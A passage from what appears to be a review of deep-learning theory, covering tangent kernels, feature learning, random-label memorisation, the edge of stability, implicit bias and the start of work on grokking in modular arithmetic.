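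Their main task was to tell dogs from horses, using over 600,000 synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. They compared a convolutional network with its infinite-width kernel and with the network's own kernel before training. They trained all three with the same loss and optimiser settings, and stopped each at its best point. The last column of the table is derived from the exponents.

| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
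|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network's own starting kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network stayed ahead of the infinite-width kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate (within the usual range), the batch size or the stopping rule. Its exponent ranged from 0.262 to 0.333, while the kernel's stayed near 0.21. The network's advantage therefore grows with the dataset, and a little tuning wouldn't remove it.

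They scaled the weights so that all three models would coincide at infinite width, which is the lazy limit. Oddly, this implies that beyond some width, a larger network must do worse. As predicted, with 4,000 training images, accuracy first rose with width and then declined towards the infinite-width kernel's. The decline was clearer in a second task, deciding whether a digit photographed on a house is odd or even, where they could test widths up to 4,096. The result applies only to the lazy scaling, so it isn't a general argument against wide networks. But it does show that ordinary networks are far from the limit that the theorem of Jacot and colleagues describes, and would do worse if they approached it.

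### When the kernel changes

If the starting kernel is the problem, a kernel from later in training might be good enough. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, using a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch (a full pass through the training data), then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and continued training the approximation. This amounts to regression with the kernel frozen at that epoch.

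Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs, rather than at the start, cut the error by at least a factor of three. Freezing it at some point between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. Fort and colleagues also measured the kernel directly and found that it changed very fast in the first few epochs, then settled to a slow, steady rate that never reached zero. A constant learning rate gave the same pattern, so the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in training didn't cause the slowdown.

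This test favors kernels taken late in training. The linear approximation includes what the network has already learned to predict, so an approximation made near the end of training is almost certain to do well. Vyas and colleagues avoid this by discarding the network's predictions, keeping only its kernel, and fitting a regression from scratch. They still find that a kernel taken from a network trained on n examples, and refitted to the same n examples, is about as accurate as the network. So the network's whole advantage over its starting kernel comes from how training changed the kernel.

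But no single frozen kernel is good enough for every amount of data. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted each to datasets of different sizes. The kernels' errors fell with exponents of only about 0.10, compared with 0.307 for the network. Kernels from networks trained on more data kept improving, up to about a million images, the most they tried.

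Vyas and colleagues also dispute that the kernel has a fast phase followed by a slow one. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the extracted kernel performed barely better than the starting kernel, and the network behaved like regression on its starting kernel. After that, the extracted kernel's error fell along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales for both error and time. Training from epoch 1 to epoch 2 therefore reduces the error by the same proportion as training from epoch 10 to epoch 20, which looks like a sharp slowdown on an ordinary plot. They consider their data compatible with the earlier measurements, so the disagreement is mostly about which scale to use. In either case, anyone who wanted to replace the network with a regression would first have to train the network to get a good kernel.

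### A fresh regression at every step

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, take the idea of repeated regression literally. Instead of approximating the whole of training with one linear model, they make a new linear approximation at every step and add up the changes:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ is the list of weights after step t, and the sum runs over all the steps. For the two-weight network, this telescoping sum is more accurate than a single linear approximation. When the network is trained to the end at a learning rate of 0.1, its output reaches 1.25. A linear approximation made at the start and evaluated at the final weights gives 0.87, while the telescoping sum gives 1.22. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum gives 1.2475.

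Jeffares and colleagues found the same in a three-layer network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With small learning rates, the error of the telescoping model was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the single approximation. The telescoping model becomes less accurate with larger steps, so Adam-type optimisers, which take larger steps, need lower learning rates for it to hold.

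The telescoping model is a discrete relative of Domingos's path kernel and also requires a full record of training. Jeffares and colleagues offer it as a tool for analysis, not as a substitute for training, and they warn that it probably takes too much computation for very large networks. It has still produced predictions that could have failed, which the formula alone did not do.

One experiment concerns gradient-boosted trees, which often beat neural networks on tables of data such as house prices. Boosting fits a small decision tree to the current errors, adds a fraction of its output to the prediction, and repeats. The resulting sum has the same form as the telescoping model and differs only in its kernel. In a tree's kernel, two inputs are similar if they end up in the same leaf, so the similarities lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1. The tangent kernel has no such bound and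 can become very large for an input unlike the training data.

This suggests that networks should lose more accuracy than trees on unusual inputs. Jeffares and colleagues tested this on housing data by raising the proportion of test inputs that were farthest from the average. As this proportion rose, the network's error grew faster than the trees', and its kernel values became more extreme. The evidence is correlational, but it supports an explanation based on how the two methods train.

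The telescoping model was also used to measure how complex a trained network's predictions are. With a squared-error loss, each prediction in the model is a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term from the starting network. The measure gives one effective parameter if every prediction is the plain average of the n labels, and n if every prediction copies a single label.

They applied this to networks of increasing width that learned to tell cats from dogs. Test error fell, then rose as the networks became just able to fit all the training data, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The number of effective parameters on the training images rose throughout, but on the test images it fell once the networks were wider than they needed to be to fit the training data. These wider networks had more weights but made simpler predictions about new images, and one can calculate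 this without the test labels.

### Learning features by regression alone

The methods so far obtain good kernels only by training a network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, found a way to do without one. Their algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a kernel regression f to the training data, with a kernel that treats nearby inputs as similar.
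2. At each training input, compute the gradient of f with respect to the input. This is the rate at which the prediction changes with each entry of the input, and not with each weight as in the tangent kernel.
3. Multiply every pair of entries in that gradient to get a square table, called the outer product, and average the tables over all the training inputs. The average is a matrix M, the average gradient outer product.
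4. Redefine distance as d(x, z)² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and return to step 1.

The kernel is exp(−γ·d(x, z)), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

Suppose the inputs have two entries and only the first matters. The first regression might have a slope of 1 along the first entry and, because of noise, slopes of +0.2 or −0.2 along the second. If the signs balance, M has 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The distance between two inputs that differ by 1 in the second entry alone then falls from 1 to 0.2. The next regression therefore treats them as near neighbours and pools their information, while differences in the first entry count as much as before.

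Each round is an ordinary regression with an exact solution, and there are no layers to backpropagate errors through. The previous section's limit on learning from few examples doesn't apply here because the kernel isn't chosen in advance.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on 121 tabular classification tasks. Its average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without the reweighting, 82.7% for the infinite-width tangent kernel, and 79.4% for a fully connected neural network. The method took 40 minutes to run on all the tasks, while the neural networks took 5 hours.

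The fairest measure of the reweighting is the 1.6-point gain over the same kernel without it. The reweighted kernel's larger lead over the neural network is little evidence about feature learning, since even the fixed kernels beat the network on these tasks. Most of the tasks are also small, with about 29 input entries on average, and the fixed kernel tended to fall further behind the reweighted one on the larger datasets.

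A more telling experiment used photographs of airplanes and trucks with a small star in one corner, white for one class and black for the other. The training set had only 553 images, 53 of them of trucks. The first regression fitted these images perfectly but scored 55.8% on a balanced test set. After repeated reweighting, M concentrated on the star's pixels and test accuracy reached 100%. A neural network behaved similarly. It fitted the training images early, when its test accuracy was about 80%, and reached 99.4% much later. Researchers call such delayed improvement grokking. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) extends this work to arithmetic with remainders, the task best known for grokking, and again finds that grokking doesn't require a neural network.

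### Do networks do the same thing?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues derived the algorithm from a conjecture about networks called the Neural Feature Ansatz. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The conjecture is that training makes WᵀW proportional to the network's average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. Each layer would then amplify the input directions that most affect the network's output.

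The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85 for networks with five hidden layers on the 121 tasks. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. For the 121 tasks, the first-layer weights started near zero, which helps the ansatz hold because random starting weights would otherwise remain in the matrix.

The gradient matrix also shows what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy, and its matrix highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

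All these results compare one property of a trained network with another, so they don't predict anything from the training procedure. The Recursive Feature Machine is more useful for prediction, because the main direction in its matrix can be computed without training the network. On 12 tasks with faces, that direction matched the main direction in a trained network's first layer with a correlation above 0.99.

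The exact form of the ansatz has needed correction. In the two-weight network v·w·x with equal weights, the first-layer quantity is w² and the squared input gradient is (v·w)² = w⁴, so the first is the square root of the second. With L equal weights in a row, the first-layer quantity is the squared gradient raised to the power 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this relation for linear networks of any depth whose layers start out balanced. They also show that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, eventually produces the same relation when the layers start out unbalanced. With four layers, a direction whose squared gradient is four times another's has only 1.4 times the weight in the first layer, not the four times that proportionality would give.

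There is no such general result for networks with activation functions. Tansley and colleagues construct such networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely but still violate the ansatz. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole, 2024) traces the correlation to an alignment that gradient descent produces early in training, but the proof covers only specific high-dimensional settings.

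Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an educated guess without a theoretical basis, although Mikhail Belkin, who helped to propose it, is among them. They start instead from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero when training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, setting the first layer's gradient to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

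λ·WᵀW = −average of (∇ₓℓ)·xᵀ

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its input x. This holds exactly at convergence. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that their theorem matches the learned features better than the ansatz does and explains why the ansatz usually works. It applies only at the end of training, however, and the right-hand side depends on the trained network.

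The 2024 *Science* version of the original paper, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, reports that the gradient matrix also captures features in convolutional networks and transformer language models. Belkin says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what matters, which seems about right. Simon and colleagues classify the ansatz as a simple empirical law, like Hooke's law for springs, and such laws can be useful well before anyone knows exactly where they fail.

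### Fine-tuning language models

The experiments above start from random weights. A fixed kernel should have a better chance of matching the network in fine-tuning, because the network already has useful features when fine-tuning begins.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) compared fine-tuning with regression on the pretrained model's tangent kernel, using 14 language tasks with few training examples. The kernel often described fine-tuning well when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The model had already learned to predict missing words in pretraining, so the new task required little change.

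Experiments with image networks fit this explanation. Calder attached new, untrained layers to a large image classifier and used them to tell birds from cats. Regression with the new layers' starting kernel did better than training the layers, and training made the kernel worse. The classifier that fed the new layers had already been trained on millions of images, so the regression used learned features even though its kernel was fixed.

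Jeffares and colleagues compared two networks as they learned CIFAR-10, one pretrained on house numbers and one starting from random weights. In the pretrained network, the gradients of the hidden and output layers changed less and settled sooner. If the gradients stay constant, averaging the weights of two separately trained copies gives the same predictions as averaging their outputs. Averaging the weights did lower accuracy less after pretraining, but the gradients in the batch normalisation layers changed more, so stable gradients can't be the whole explanation.

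More recently, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse the fine-tuning of language models step by step rather than with one linear model for the whole process. They track how a correction to one response changes the probability of others, and use this to explain why long training on pairs of better and worse responses can make even the better ones less likely. Their analysis is closer to the telescoping model than to a single kernel regression. The 14-task result doesn't imply that a fixed kernel would also describe weeks of post-training with rewards.

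Regression with fixed features roughly matches a network when good features exist before fitting begins, either because the task is easy or because earlier training supplied them. In those cases a person can calculate, without training the network further, roughly what it will learn. When a network starts from random weights on a harder task, only regressions that revise their features as they fit can match it. Most of these take their features from the network's training, so they can explain its predictions only after it has been trained. The Recursive Feature Machine is the main exception, but so far it reproduces only the first layer.

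## Experiments on training as optimisation

The description of training as optimisation predicts only that the loss will fall, which it usually does. It is less clear whether a network whose training loss is almost zero must have learned anything that applies to new inputs.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by cutting the connection between inputs and labels. They replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes, chosen at random, which left nothing to learn except the list of labels. They kept the learning rate and other settings unchanged, but for the results below they switched off regularisers, the usual methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay and training on altered copies of the images.

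| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Random guessing scores 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started fitting them sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of thing. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels without retuning.

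The final training loss alone couldn't show which of these networks had learned to recognise dogs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what makes optimisation easy must differ from what makes networks generalise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised. The networks therefore learned the pattern in the remaining labels and memorised the random ones.

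Memorising training data takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs with d entries each. The construction projects each input onto a line, giving one number per input, and sorts the numbers. Hidden unit j gets a threshold just below the j-th number, so it outputs zero for all earlier inputs. The first unit's output weight can then fit the first label, the second unit's can correct the remaining error on the second input, and so on, without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For 50,000 color images of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 102,352 weights, whereas the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

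These results undermined a standard explanation of generalisation, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs. If a class of models is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best model in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average. A good fit is strong evidence when this value is near 0 and guarantees nothing when it is near 1. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this quantity directly, and the result is close to 1. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this rules out explanations based only on the architecture's capacity, but it isn't evidence against generalisation in deep networks. An explanation must also involve the data, the training algorithm or the particular solution.

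Regularisers alone don't explain why networks generalise. Adding weight decay and cropped copies of the images raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised it from 59.8% to 77.8%. That second gain is large, but 59.8% accuracy across 1,000 classes means the network was already generalising without regularisers.

Networks can still learn something useful from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained image networks on random labels and then fine-tuned them on new images. Training on random labels sometimes helped fine-tuning, because the network had learned properties of the images themselves. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had specialised in the random labels.

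### Perfect fits that generalise badly

Zhang and colleagues changed the data, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, kept the true labels and changed the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some random pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised them all. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

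The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network. In every case, training accuracy was above 99.9%.

| Training on the true labels | From ordinary random weights | From the memorising network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
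| With altered copies and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The two networks in the first row have the same architecture, data, loss and update rule, and both fit the training set perfectly, but one has a test accuracy 29 percentage points higher. Their different starting weights led to different answers on new inputs, whereas in the two-weight network v·w·x, different starting weights led to different final weights but the same function.

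Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, relative to the size of the final weights. Plain training moved them by 0.95 from an ordinary start but by only 0.21 from the memorising network, where it made the smallest change that would fit the true labels. Adding momentum, altered copies and the penalty moved the weights by 12.4 from the memorising network.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation contributes much more to generalisation than researchers had thought. Their table only partly supports this. Momentum alone closed almost the whole gap between the two starting points, and momentum changes the update rule without adding a preference for simple functions to the loss. One of those starting points is also very artificial, and plain training from ordinary random weights reached 84.8% with no regulariser. The experiment is better evidence that gradient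 descent is a local search, which tends to find a fit near its starting point.

### The edge of stability

The prediction that the loss falls also turns out to be wrong over short periods. To see why, take the simplest possible loss, a bowl L(x) = ½λx², where λ is its curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step at learning rate η takes

x → x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)·x

Each step multiplies x by the same factor. The steps converge to the bottom of the bowl only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the bottom and lands farther up the opposite side.

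*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x goes from 1 to −0.8 to 0.64 and shrinks to about 0.01 after 20 steps. At a learning rate of 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and each step multiplies x by −1.2, so x grows to about 38 after 20 steps.

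A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions in weight space. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and the textbook advice is to choose a learning rate η low enough that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training, using all the training data at every step to avoid noise from random batches. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. If the loss had been quadratic, the weights would have diverged to infinity. Instead, the loss resumed its decline, with frequent rises along the way, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

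When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately rose again and stopped near 300. They found the same behavior in convolutional networks and in a small transformer trained on text. With ordinary momentum of strength β, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness rose to that value.

Staying below the limit is possible but slow. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training would therefore require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished in 329 steps.

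The two-weight network shows how the learning rate can determine which solution training reaches. For one example with input 1 and a squared-error loss, the sharpness at a perfect fit is w² + v², which equals the tangent kernel. Starting from w = 0.1 and v = 2.5, a learning rate of 0.1 leads to weights of about 0.49 and 2.53, where the sharpness is about 6.7. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent can't settle at that solution because its sharpness exceeds the limit of 4. The loss rises from 0.5 to 2.4 and then 3.9 before falling, and training ends with weights of about −1.02 and −1.22, where the sharpness is 2.5. Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but the hidden unit's activity is about twice as large in the second and has the opposite sign.

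This is one of the few cases in which a number from the training code can be used to predict a measurable property of the trained network. But with the small random batches of ordinary training, the sharpness doesn't settle at any value that a formula gives, although larger steps and smaller batches still lower it. With the cross-entropy loss, it usually drops at the end of training. Cohen and colleagues don't know why the sharpness rises, and they don't claim that it is related to generalisation.

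### Smooth descent with a curvature penalty

The 2021 experiments did not explain why training does not diverge when the curvature is above the limit. A loss with two variables, L = ½·z·x², shows the mechanism. Here z is the curvature in the x direction. The gradient for z is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every swing in x also lowers the curvature. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so the limit is 20, and training starts at x = 1 and z = 21. The swings grow at first, but after ten steps the curvature has dropped to 19.9 and they begin to shrink.

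Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. Suppose the weights swing by an amount x around an average position w, along the sharpest direction u. Expanding the gradient to one more term than textbooks normally use gives

gradient at (w + x·u) ≈ ∇L(w) + x·S(w)·u + ½x²·∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. Over many swings x averages to zero, so the middle term cancels. The last term survives because x² is never negative. The average position therefore moves smoothly according to

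dw/dt = −η·[∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². This is ordinary downhill motion plus a penalty on sharpness that nobody wrote into the loss.

Cohen and colleagues derive σ² from the experimental finding that sharpness stops rising at 2/η. The penalty must therefore exactly cancel the sharpness's tendency to rise, and only one value of σ² achieves that. They call the resulting path the central flow. When several directions reach the limit at once, the same reasoning gives a table of variances and covariances instead of a single σ².

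They then ran the central flow and real gradient descent from the same starting weights on several architectures. The two stayed close together in weight space over thousands of steps, while plain downhill motion without the penalty drifted away. The flow also predicted the size of the swings, the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the picture of steady descent holds for the averaged path, though the penalty makes that descent slower than plain downhill motion from the same point. In this account, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and which regions of weight space are too sharp to enter.

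The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, with ReLU, and with cross-entropy loss. It doesn't yet cover random batches or momentum. Computing it takes more work than training the network, so it is practical only for small networks on small datasets and can't replace a training run. Cohen and colleagues don't address generalisation, and they acknowledge that the theory gives the strength of the sharpness penalty but not its effect on the function the network learns.

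### The case for the optimiser

Implicit bias is one explanation of why training usually finds weights that generalise. The clearest case is linear regression, in which gradient descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Theodosis gives a short proof in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. Every update adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of training inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a component at right angles to all the training inputs, so its sum of squared weights is larger.

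However, the length of a solution alone is a poor predictor of how well it generalises. Zhang and colleagues found the shortest solution that exactly fitted a training set of handwritten digits, and its test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter reduced the error to 0.6% but increased the solution's length from about 220 to 390.

Deep networks have no equally simple rule, but there is plenty of evidence that they favour simple functions. Theodosis describes measurements in which a linear classifier could account for all of a network's performance until the network did nearly as well as the best linear classifier. Simon and colleagues report that noise from small batches strengthens this bias in the deep linear networks that learn strong patterns before weak ones.

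Others explain the preference through flatness. The noise from random batches should shake the weights out of narrow valleys and leave them in wide ones. A solution in a wide valley needs less precise weights, which is a kind of simplicity. Some optimisers are designed to find wide valleys, and they do improve test accuracy. But flatness can't be the whole explanation, because the two solutions of the two-weight network have sharpness of 6.7 and 2.5 yet compute exactly the same function, and so generalise identically.

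Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed, and that the choice of optimiser, like the choice of architecture, affects which functions a network can reach in practice. They compare plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo, which estimates how a change to one weight alters the gradients of others. Plain gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, then has to undo part of the change. Pascanu and colleagues expect this wasted movement to spread what the network learns over more of its capacity than necessary.

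In one experiment, small networks trained with different optimisers learned three versions of the digit task in succession, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy on all three at the end, mostly because it forgot less of the earlier ones. Its hidden activity also varied along fewer directions than the other networks' did, although they all started from the same weights. In another experiment, a network learned two digits at a time, and accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't help.

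These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues call the examples closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method. Still, the examples illustrate that two networks can score about the same on a task but store what they have learned differently. The difference becomes visible with further training, though test accuracy on that task would not reveal it.

Gradient training can fail to learn a function that the network is able to compute. Suppose each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the entries in some hidden subset. Theodosis shows that a small ReLU network can compute this function, and that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can identify the subset from about 2d examples. Gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the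 labels they produce are uncorrelated with each other, so the part of the squared gradient that depends on the right subset is typically about 1/2^d of the total. With 50 entries, that is less than one part in 10^15. The loss on fresh examples then hardly falls, although weights with zero loss exist.

### The case for the architecture

The rival explanation is that gradient descent hardly matters, because most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise anyway. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this by drawing all of a network's weights at random, and redrawing them until the network classified every training example correctly. The resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Another gradient-free method, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help, gave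 similar results.

The guessing experiment is only practical with small training sets. If a random network gets each of n two-way labels right about half the time, it gets them all right about once in 2^n attempts, or roughly once in 1,000 for ten images and once in a million for twenty. Random networks do somewhat better than this because their answers follow patterns, but nobody can run the test on 50,000 images. The experiment shows that gradient descent isn't necessary for generalising from a handful of examples, but no method generalises very well from so few.

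Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison for networks of different widths and depths, also with few examples. Making networks wider improved generalisation, but only when stochastic gradient descent had trained them. Making them deeper worsened it by about as much in random networks as in trained ones. So even in the setting that suits guessing best, the optimiser explains why width helps, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

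Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, found a way to study larger training sets. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Among random networks that fit the data, the probability of f is then

P(f given the data) = P(f) / P(data)

if f fits the data, and zero otherwise. P(data) is the probability that a random network fits. This is Bayes' rule, with random weights as the prior. Mingard and colleagues compared it with how often stochastic gradient descent ended at each function over many runs, where two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on a small test set. The two probabilities agreed closely over many orders of magnitude, and both were concentrated on simple functions with low error. The choice of optimiser and its settings had a smaller effect.

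They couldn't sample P(f) directly, for the same reason that limits guessing, so they estimated it with a formula for infinitely wide random networks. Such networks don't learn features, so the agreement is most convincing for tasks like digit recognition, where fixed features already do well. It is weaker evidence about tasks where ordinary networks outperform fixed kernels.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues changed the prior to see whether generalisation changed with it. Their networks took seven binary inputs, so there were 2^128 possible functions. With ordinary starting weights, random networks are strongly biased towards simple functions. Starting a deep network with much larger weights weakens this bias, and trained networks then generalised worse on simple targets. The prior also accurately predicted which functions training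 reached. Because the experiment manipulated the prior and tested a prediction, it is better evidence than the earlier correlation. But larger starting weights also change where gradient descent begins, so part of the result could be due to the optimiser.

### Why simple functions take up more room

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains how some solutions can occupy far more of weight space than others. For example, the network f(x) = v·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) has three weights. It outputs zero for every input whenever v = 0, whatever the values of the other two weights. It computes 0.25·x₁ only when two conditions hold, v·w₁ = 0.25 and v·w₂ = 0.

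If the weights are drawn at random, the fraction of draws with a loss below some small tolerance ε is proportional to ε^½ for the zero function and to ε for the other. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter cuts the first fraction by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The exponent, ½ or 1 here, is the learning coefficient λ (a different λ from the curvature above). In ordinary statistical models, where each setting of the parameters gives a different function, λ is always half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, meaning that many settings can give the same function, and λ can be much smaller.

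Watanabe proved that for large n the logarithm of the posterior probability near a solution is approximately

−n·L − λ·ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the solution's average loss. Between two solutions that fit equally well, the one with the smaller coefficient wins. With 10,000 examples, a difference of ½ in λ makes it 100 times as probable. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which is how a network with billions of them can behave like a simple model.

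The theorem applies to weights drawn from the Bayesian posterior, whereas gradient descent follows a path from one starting point. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that the two methods often reach similar solutions, but Liu and colleagues' memorising network is a clear exception. If well-generalising solutions occupy most of the volume, a random draw would almost certainly have landed on one, but plain gradient descent stayed close to its bad starting point. The volume explanation therefore depends on an ordinary random start, so it isn't fully independent of the training procedure.

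### Is deep learning different from other methods?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that much of this puzzle comes from judging networks by the wrong theory. Much simpler models can also fit noise perfectly and still generalise, or improve as parameters outnumber examples. One example is a polynomial of very high degree, with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of x. It can fit almost anything, but it uses high powers only when the data require them. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference among functions that doesn't exclude any of them.

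Zhang and colleagues' own results support him. A kernel regression that fitted every training label exactly reached 1.2% error on handwritten digits, and adding a regulariser didn't lower the error. A similar regression on CIFAR-10, using features from a convolutional network with random filters, had a test error of 17%, which a regulariser lowered only to 15%. Neither method can have learned its features, since the filters were never trained.

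Wilson also argues that long-standing theory can handle the random-label experiment, provided that it measures the solution instead of the architecture. One such result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the number of bits needed to write down the trained network in a code fixed before training. Suppose a network fits 50,000 true labels and compresses to 4,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error on new images is at most about 17%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't usually be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because that is how much information the labels contain. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which guarantees nothing, as it should. The architecture can be the same in both cases.

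This is a good reply to the claim that generalisation in deep learning defies all existing theory. It is also more compatible with explanations that credit the optimiser than it might seem, because a soft preference for simple solutions can come from the update rule as easily as from the architecture, and the bound holds in either case. But K depends on the trained weights, and nobody can calculate it from the data, loss, architecture and update rule, so the bound can certify a trained network but can't predict what training will produce. Wilson makes an exception for representation learning, which he considers relatively distinctive of deep networks, and a count of bits doesn't show which representations a network has learned.

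## Small networks taken apart after training

To find out which representations a network has learned, researchers have to look inside it. This is easiest with a small network and a task that people already know how to solve. The best-studied task is modular addition. Adding two numbers mod 113 means adding them normally and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so a network could memorise all the answers.

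### Memorising first, generalising later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables like this one. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the input, and ordinary layers to process the information at each position. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no indication that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

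Their most dramatic run trained a network on half of all pairs for division mod 97. The network got almost every training pair right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the remaining pairs until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

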